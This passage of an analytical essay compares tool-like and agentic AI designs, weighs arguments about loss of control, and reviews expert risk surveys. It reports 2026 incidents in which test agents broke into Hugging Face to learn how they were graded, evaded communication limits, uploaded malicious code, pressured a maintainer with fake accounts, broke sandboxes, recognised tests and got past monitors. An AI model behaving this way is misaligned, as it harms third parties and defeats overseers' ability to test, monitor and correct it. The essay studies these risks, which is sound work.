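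Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. The services he proposes would make an AGI agent easier to build, and he expects that someone will build one unless others actively prevent it. The services could also help criminals, produce addictive products, or interact so that together they behave like an agent nobody designed.

AI development since 2019 has partly matched his account. Frontier labs usually train a model and then release a fixed version, so development and use are separate, as he recommended. But he expected broad ability to come mainly from combining many focused components, and the labs have instead got most of it by training one model on a vast range of material. The same model can translate a letter, write software and plan a cyberattack, so its developer has to find other ways to keep it to one task.

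### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build AI that is intelligent but has no agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the range of actions open to a system. A fully paralysed person, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The paper suggests using it to help scientists, to check the actions of AI agents, and to help researchers build a safe superintelligence.

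A system that only makes predictions can still influence the world. An election forecast, for example, may change how people vote. Bengio and his co-authors suggest asking the system about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect on events.

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, is developing the idea. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in three stages:

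1. Software labels the training data. It records most text as a claim that someone made, with details such as the source and date. It reserves plain factual form for measurements, proofs, the results of computations, and hypotheses whose truth is unknown.
2. Developers train a Predictor on the labelled data. For a statement *y* in a context *x*, it estimates *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*), the probability that an ideal reasoner would give *y* after starting from a set of prior beliefs and updating them on all *n* pieces of data. For harder questions, another model proposes intermediate steps, such as a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor averages over them.
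3. Separate code decides whether to release the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount.

The labels should stop the Predictor from treating what people say as true. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the Predictor has to explain why they wrote it, and the best explanation is that they are mistaken.

The rule for releasing an answer compares the odds of harm with and without it. Suppose a system withholds any answer that more than doubles those odds. It would withhold an answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by about 10, but release one that raises the chance from 50% to 60%, which multiplies them by only 1.5. The second answer adds far more expected harm, so a sensible threshold has to depend on how dangerous the situation already is.

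The Predictor's main safety feature is that training never rewards it for what happens after it answers. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training gives it no incentive to do so. For example, if a disaster required 20 independent underestimates, each with a 10% chance of happening by accident, the chance of all 20 happening would be one in 100 billion billion.

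Mistakes with a common cause are not independent. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, the Predictor will miss it every time. The proof does not rule this out, because it defines danger by the same probabilities that the Predictor learns to estimate. The proof also does not cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. The paper specifies what the labelling software must do but does not provide it, so the proof applies to a design that nobody has yet built in full.

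LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). The first is a guardrail that estimates the chance that another company's AI will cause harm and blocks actions that are too risky. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026) describes two planned experiments. In one, LawZero will train small models with its own method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. In the other, it will adapt existing open-weight models. This loses the mathematical guarantees but could quickly show whether models become more honest without becoming less capable. LawZero had raised about $35 million, but a version that could rival frontier models would cost billions. Critics cited in the same interview summary fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

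Bengio has also moved towards building agents. He told Wiblin that the world is demanding agents and that the Predictor can become one. A program would query the Predictor for how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely, then carry out a good one. Karnofsky wanted to leave that last step to people. Bengio believes that he can give such an agent similar guarantees, but the published proof covers only the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agents as a subject of current research.

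### Aguirre's alternative

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would allow most kinds of AI and rule out only systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A program that predicts protein structures is highly intelligent in one field and does nothing on its own. A self-driving car has more autonomy, but only on the road. A chatbot is general but responds only when prompted. The proposal would allow all three in principle, although Aguirre says that permitted systems would still pose many risks.

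In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, he recommends developing many such forms of AI along with the institutions to manage them. He concludes that general capability should stay at roughly human level, which he thinks would leave room for an enormous AI industry in medicine, research and consumer products.

The weak point is that a permitted system can easily become a forbidden one. A developer can turn a chatbot into an agent by letting it use other software and feeding the results back to it until a job is done. Coding agents already work this way. Rules would therefore need to limit how people run models as well as how labs train them.

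### The case that agents will win

Bengio himself thinks the commercial pressure to automate work is "irresistible", according to Fortune (2026). In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives the fullest argument that this pressure will lead agents to displace tool AIs. Gwern argues that agents have both an economic and a technical advantage.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits the whole process. Suppose a financial report takes nine hours to draft and one hour to check. An AI that drafts it in a minute makes the whole job about 10 times faster. If the company also drops the human check, the job becomes 600 times faster. As the AI improves, the company gains more by removing the person.

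People working with computers may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where players may consult computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, including clicking on the wrong square. Gwern adds that users want advice only as a means to an end, just as they want directions only to reach a destination. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that labs build agents because users want them. It adds that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its engineers intended that.

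The economic argument is strong as a forecast of what companies will do if nobody stops them, but it does not show that people need agents to get the benefits. Taking humans out of decisions matters most in trading, war and other contests where a small lead in speed decides who wins. In drug development, by contrast, a doctor who spends an hour checking a proposed drug adds almost nothing to the years that trials take. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents.

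The technical argument is that a system learns better if it can choose what to do. It can pick the most informative data, decide how long to work on a problem and run its own experiments. A medical trial that reviews its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. Gwern offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only communicate, so it can do whatever a tool can. He notes that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

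This argument depends on a very broad idea of action. Gwern counts both changes to the outside world and a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine. A tool can make that second kind of choice without any power over people, and it can propose experiments for people to carry out. Bengio and his co-authors claimed in 2025 that a Scientist AI could design experiments from its probabilities alone, without learning by trial and error. Language models also get much of their knowledge by predicting existing text, before any training in how to act.

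Current practice gives Gwern some support. Labs now routinely use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its behaviour. LawZero regards it as one of the main sources of unwanted goals and wants to avoid the forms that reward effects on the world. Nobody has yet shown that a system trained in LawZero's way can match the best models, so how much capability, if any, developers would give up by avoiding agents remains unknown.

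### Knowing which tools to build

Another argument for general systems is that, without them, people would not know which specialised tools to build. A protein predictor is useful only because biologists already knew that protein structure mattered. The next important problem may be one that no human has thought of or that lies between fields.

An AGI that only matched human ability would not solve this problem on its own, since it would choose questions about as well as we do. Large numbers of them might still examine far more possibilities than human researchers have time for. A superintelligence would have a clearer advantage but also carry more risk.

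Either way, the argument favours generality more than autonomy. Choosing a good question requires wide knowledge, but a system could list promising questions without acting on them. Karnofsky's tool or a Scientist AI could do this, and so could Drexler's services, because some of them would suggest and develop others. If the argument is right, it weakens the case for relying only on narrow programs, but not the case for a general adviser.

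### What the results show so far

Specialised AI has had some of its clearest successes in forecasting storms. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, which gives people about one more day to prepare. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Michael Lowry (September 2026) found that in the season up to 6 September the model predicted storm paths up to 30% better than the official forecasts at five days, but only matched them on storm strength.

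This shows that a narrow tool can beat experts at a task with a clear goal and plenty of past data. Forecasters also find out within days whether a prediction was right. Many scientific problems have none of these advantages, so we can infer little from this success about whether a narrow tool could find, say, the cause of Alzheimer's disease.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening among about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The trial has not shown that AI-supported screening reduces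 deaths.

Earlier results from the trial are relevant to Gwern's economic argument. AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to an ecancer report (January 2026). Radiologists still did more than half of the reading, so by Amdahl's law their time still limited the service, but hospitals gained accuracy and saved time. Screening programmes do not have to work faster than a rival, so they can keep sharing the reading between radiologists and AI for as long as that works.

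Rentosertib, a drug Insilico Medicine found with AI to treat lung scarring, is at an earlier stage. The company announced the start of a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026). The drug's progress shows that AI can help produce a drug good enough to reach Phase 3. The trial will test whether it works well enough for approval, which the lead investigator expects to take three to four years if all goes well. A more general AI might have found a better molecule, but its developers would still have had to wait for the patients' results.

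General models have their best results in mathematics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

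Specialists had failed to make these discoveries for decades, and they required new ideas as well as calculation. They are the best evidence that general models can do more than repeat what people know. But mathematics is unusually easy to check. The models' proof of local smoothing was in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, within a day of its discovery. No program can verify a new drug in a day, so we can't infer from success in mathematics how much general models would speed up medicine.

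The proofs also do not show that a specialised system would have failed. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, allows a closer comparison. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached that standard on the 2024 problems. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. A year later, a version of Gemini, the company's general model, reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, although DeepMind had given it some specialised help by preparing it with worked solutions and hints.

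General models have also begun to control robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is good evidence of generality but not of usefulness, since a robot that failed about four times in ten would be a bad nurse or builder, and real rooms are harder than simulated ones.

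Specialised tools already deliver medical and practical benefits where people have defined the problem and collected the data, but general models now have the stronger record in open-ended discovery. A proof is text, however, so mathematicians can use one without letting the model that wrote it control anything. So far, there is much better evidence that benefits require generality than that they require AI to act freely in the world.

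### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal for research, whatever the systems can do. They describe six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people share a term and wrongly assume that they share an aim.
- Supercharging bad science: vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute. A researcher may say that a model has "imagination", for example, without testing for anything like the human ability.
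- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a choice about which abilities matter as purely technical, when it is partly political or ethical.
- Goal lottery: money, luck or fashion decides the goal. Researchers pursue top scores on popular tests, for example, although the scores often predict performance in real use poorly.
- Generality debt: researchers rely on a system's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for.
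- Normalised exclusion: the people whom a system will affect, and experts from other fields, have little say in its aims.

"Generality debt" is named after "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. A team building a hurricane model has to decide at the start what to predict, how accurately and for whom, while a team building a general model can put off these decisions until someone uses it in a hospital or a court. By then, changing the design may be expensive. Leaving the model's purpose vague also hides an ethical choice about which kinds of generality are worth having.

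Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a related argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a system advertised as "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment" has no such conditions, so nobody can say what a complete test would include.

One reply is that researchers can test a broad system one task at a time. If a general model reads mammograms, a hospital can put it through the same trial as a specialised program. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept part of this. They cite Saxon and colleagues' finding that "holistic" tests of AI are in practice collections of specific tasks and can validly measure performance on those tasks. But the tasks often differ from what users need.

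Testing tasks separately also misses failures that occur when a system combines them. An assistant might pass one test on reading email and another on making payments, yet send money to a criminal because an email contained instructions to do so. If it can do 1,000 tasks, there are 499,500 pairs to check. A hurricane model doesn't need to be tested for this failure because it can't make payments.

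Another reply is that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that careful definitions may avoid some of the traps. But they think AGI appeals as a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with pursuing many specific goals. They also expect the term to attract hype however carefully researchers define it. If the field needs one overall goal, they would choose benefiting human beings.

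The mathematics results weaken the suggestion that pursuing AGI leads mainly to bad science, since a checked proof is sound whatever its makers were aiming for. The argument for having several goals still holds. One of the paper's examples is the long neglect of neural networks while the AI industry put its money into expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to one field. That investment in specialised tools failed, so the example is a reason to avoid putting everything into one approach, whether general or specialised.

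The testing problem depends partly on how people use a system. A company can restrict a general model to the tasks and combinations it has tested. It would then be using the model much like a specialised tool, although the model would still have other abilities that people could use if the restrictions failed.

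## The risk of losing control

Bostrom and Jones calculate how much risk would be worth accepting, but they do not try to work out how large the risk is. The main argument that it is large concerns loss of control:

1. People can build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Nobody knows a method that ensures such systems will pursue what their makers intend.
3. Many different goals would give a system reasons to gain resources and resist correction.
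4. A system that capable could succeed.
5. Therefore building one now risks a permanent catastrophe.

In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that extinction would be so bad that even a low probability of it deserves attention, and that anyone who says there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

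The psychologist Steven Pinker complained in 2023 that people who fear AI build long chains of reasoning out of "one dubious assumption after another" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). Long chains do quickly become less likely to be true. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. To get close to 90%, each premise needs a chance of about 97%. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares. It is a small one for Bengio, because even if each premise has only a 50% chance, there is still a 6% chance that all four are true.

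### Whether people can build such systems

Bengio points to decades of steady improvement in what AI can do. He sees no scientific reason to think that human intelligence is the maximum possible, since computers already beat people at many specialised tasks. He adds that a system would not need every human ability to be dangerous. If it matched the best AI researchers, its developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies around the clock, and they might produce a superintelligence within months.

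Pinker disputes the idea of intelligence behind this premise. In the autumn of 2026, he argued about it publicly with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander had challenged him to a live debate, which Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considers such debates a spectator sport. He offered written arguments instead. Alexander (2026) answered them in October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker published a much longer reply in November.

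Pinker and *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* both object to treating intelligence as a single scale. Pinker adds that any intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that he is using "intelligent" only in the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If each generation of models improves on the last, one will eventually overtake people unless progress stops first, and he knows of no good argument that it will stop just below the human level. He also cites evidence that mental abilities tend to go together. Psychologists have found this in humans, rats and primates, and the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets. Alexander notes that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple sums, but GPT-4 did.

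Alexander has the better case on whether progress will continue. Pinker is right that knowledge requires experiments, but this limits the speed of a system's learning more than the amount it could learn. A system that had to wait for laboratory results could still learn more from them than any person would.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies transform society over decades, because people have to develop applications, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025),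 they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think it is a mistake to compare AI with unaided people, since people will have AI too. They doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use it, except in a few areas, such as chess, where speed is decisive. To make this testable, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

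Recent forecasting results are still consistent with that prediction, but only just. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. In spring 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. If this trend continues much longer, the prediction will fail.

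### Whether anyone knows how to make them safe

A modern AI model's behaviour comes from a training process that engineers design, not from code they write line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted", and argue that training for a result does not reliably produce a system that aims at that result. They compare this to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who liked energy-rich food. People ended up liking sweetness itself, so they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

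Bengio applies a worry like Bostrom's about powerful searches to safety rules written in ordinary language. If a system cannot easily reach its goal while obeying every reading of the rule, its search for a solution also becomes a search for loopholes. For example, a system told to raise a hospital's survival rate without harming any patient might have the hospital turn away the sickest people. A more capable system would find more loopholes, including ones its makers had not thought of.

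Pinker argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that a system clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to understand what people meant, since weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. He still calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", including the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything, even human bodies, into paperclips. The usual reply is that a system could understand what people want without being motivated to do it, just as a fraudster understands what his victims want.

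Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations would stop a badly flawed system early, because they let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a company told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the company would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider guaranteed alignment unrealistic and would rather rely on ordinary engineering controls, such as regular audits, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access.

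A system might behave well only while it is weak or being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception "a mere engineering problem" that developers can detect and fix. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can test only systems too weak to take over, so the first system capable of doing so would have to be safe on the first attempt. A central question in the dispute is therefore whether tests can reveal how a model will behave outside them. Events in 2026 provided the first substantial evidence on this question.

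### The testing incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several labs disclosed that their models had attacked real computer systems during tests. In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) also describes agents that used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions on doing so.

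Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Testers had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

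A separate incident in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), did involve deception. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against cyberattacks. The institute says no harm resulted.

AISI then replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When testers told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. This is good evidence against Pinker's view that understanding is enough, because the model could identify the harm and still attacked.

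The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, including the one at AISI, at Level 2 on the institute's scale of warnings. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out this five-level scale. Level 0 is normal operation, Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same problem.

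Kapoor and Narayanan report that AI safety researchers mostly blamed alignment for the incidents, while security specialists mostly blamed careless companies. They think both groups have a point. Known precautions would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but developers will need better ones as agents improve. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and would spend additional money on controlling agents before spending it on aligning them.

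They also concede that in their 2025 essay they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

The incidents support the claim that no known method ensures good behaviour, since these companies have strong reasons to prevent such attacks and still failed. The incidents do not show how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because hacking was the assigned task in many of the tests. They also do not show that the models had ambitious goals of their own, since in most of the reported cases the agents were trying to complete a task or get a good score.

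#### Newer models and the problem of monitoring

Newer models do better on such tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports on a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Newer Claude models also attacked less often in AISI's replays of the July incident.

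But the newer models also noted more often that they might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising tests. The results cannot show how much, and Anthropic itself says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

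Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In the same report, AISI also found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

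These findings matter for Kapoor and Narayanan's "continuity hypothesis", the expectation that dangerous behaviour will become visible while agents are still far from causing serious harm and still bad at hiding what they do. The 2026 incidents fit this well and provoked a fierce public reaction. But the hypothesis is reassuring only if people can still see the behaviour as agents improve. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that AI also improves the detection of deception and that developers can inspect a model's internal workings, but AISI's results suggest that detection is not clearly keeping up.

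### Reasons to gain resources and resist correction

A system can seek power without valuing it. Suppose an agent's only goal is to prove a theorem. It will have a better chance with more computing power, and it will fail if someone switches it off. The same is true of an agent whose goal is to make money or cure a disease. The same few means are useful for very different goals, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

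Bengio adds two other ways a system could come to protect itself. A few people might welcome AI rulers and deliberately give a system the goal of protecting itself. A system trained to seek reward might also take control of whatever delivers the reward, and would then have a reason to stop people from taking that control back.

In 2022 Steven Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a forum post about the two men's exchange that year, objected that he had missed the argument. They were right, because the argument, known as instrumental convergence, assumes only that power would help a system achieve its goals.

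A better objection is that power helps much more with some goals than with others. Drexler's translation service, for example, has finished its task once it returns the text, so staying switched on would not help it. A system has a strong reason to resist correction only if it pursues a distant or open-ended goal.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that reinforcement learning is notorious for producing the wrong goals when developers use it to maximise a single measure over a long period. One agent trained to race boats in a video game learned to circle the same few targets for points and never finished the race. They expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

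The Hugging Face incident makes that expectation less plausible. The agents there were also pursuing a score, and they were effective enough to break into a company. The break-in was a means to the score, which makes it a small example of instrumental convergence. It is much weaker evidence that an agent would resist being switched off, because the agent would have to care about what happens after the task.

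### Whether such a system could succeed

Bengio compares a conflict with superintelligence to the European invasions of the Americas, in which much better technology led to catastrophe for the weaker side. People and countries usually make deals because neither side can be sure of defeating the other, but a superintelligence might be sure it would win. It might also be willing to use biological weapons, which human attackers mostly avoid because the disease could spread back to them.

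Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can predict the outcome without knowing how it would come about. A beginner who plays Stockfish, a strong chess program, can be confident that he will lose even though he cannot say which moves will beat him.

Narayanan and Kapoor think games are a poor guide to real tasks, few of which depend on fast calculation as chess does. They also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people can lose control of a system only after it turns capability into power. Those who fear superintelligence assume that nobody can prevent that step, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent it by limiting what AI systems can access and by protecting likely targets. For example, governments can restrict dangerous biological materials whether the person ordering them got help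 from an AI or from a library.

Narayanan and Kapoor's defence depends on people having AI on their side, which is less certain than it sounds. If defenders use a similar model to check a dangerous one, both models may have the same flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that people now add little to a chess computer's play. If the same happens in cyber defence, the people in charge will have formal control but little understanding of what they approve. People might also give power to AI systems, which would then not need to seize it.

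The critics Kapoor and Narayanan have moved closer to this premise on hacking. In 2025 they wrote that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the balance in their favour. They now consider it plausible that more capable agents will upset that balance, and they call for urgent action. They still think hacking is unusual, because agents can do all of it on their own. They would therefore prepare for each specific danger, such as cyberattacks or engineered diseases. Many safety researchers think the list of dangers has no end, so no set of specific defences could be complete.

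Pinker's November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with a detailed scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write. In one ending, an AI hides its aims until people believe it is aligned, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Each added detail makes such a story less likely, so Pinker is right not to treat it as a probable future. But the argument requires only that an AI have at least one way to succeed, which makes the premise easier to defend but harder to test.

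Even people who accept the conclusion about risk can disagree about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the failure of a few systems. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm when something goes wrong. They also argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Alexander and Pinker are closer on policy than the tone of their letters suggests. Robbins (2026) observes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in the novelist's voice, that both men think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it but not ban it.

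### What AI researchers estimate

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 of them, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different respondents received different versions of the question:

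| Version of the question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 10% |

The answers varied widely. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave a probability of roughly 10% or more (IFLScience, *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*). One in ten gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes in the range of human extinction (VentureBeat, *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*). Yet 68% thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, which is consistent with seeing a serious chance of disaster.

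The 2024 edition covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of the same outcome, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority (Alexander, 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

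Estimates by well-known individuals differ even more. Alexander cites a range of 10% to 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun. LeCun is not worried. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

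Some critics suspect that such warnings are a form of advertising. An article in Lawfare accepts that the Hugging Face break-in was real, but argues that OpenAI presented it in a way that made its models look powerful. The wish to advertise may explain some company statements, but it cannot explain the surveys, since most of the researchers in them do not work for AI companies.

### What the estimates can support

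Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these probabilities have no proper basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists calculated from physical laws whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) recounts that they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable records or laws for superintelligence. Robbins quotes Pinker as calling such estimates "moods with decimal points".

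The 2023 survey supports part of this criticism. The question about catastrophes caused by AI advances should have received the higher estimate, because it includes those caused by people failing to control AI. Its median was instead half as high, so wording alone can apparently double the typical estimate.

That is enough to change the result of a calculation. In one of Jones's scenarios, the highest acceptable risk of extinction was 4.9%. An estimate of 5% is just above that limit, and 10% is about twice the limit.

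The figures also refer to different things. The researchers estimated the overall risk, allowing for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence or that someone finds a way to control it first. Yudkowsky and Soares say what would happen if someone built it with present methods. A person who agreed with them completely could still put the overall risk at 5% if that person were confident that people would stop in time.

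Bengio takes a middle position. He trusts the surveys' 5% median to some extent, much as he would trust economists' long-term forecasts, but says it should not drive policy alone. He uses it mainly to answer people who compare concern about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide how one lives. A 5% chance is not tiny, and the surveys are good enough to support this answer because it would be the same at 2% or 10%.

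Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. A speculative risk can still be worth taking seriously, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research into AI risks. But AI risk may be harder to measure than an asteroid's path, because an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

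## Concentration of power

An AI that always obeyed could still be dangerous, because it might obey the wrong people. Concentration of power differs from loss of control because somebody can still correct or stop the AI, and the danger depends on who that is.

Concentration of power also differs from wealth inequality. The danger begins when courts, voters, rivals and employees can no longer restrain the people at the top. Great wealth can help a group escape these checks, but they may still work in a very unequal country, where courts can make a billionaire pay damages and the government can tax or break up a rich company. Wealth isn't required either, since a general with little money can take over a poor country.

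People who fear that general AI would concentrate power give four reasons: it is expensive to build, it would make human work less valuable, it would replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and a lead in AI research might grow by itself.

### The cost of building

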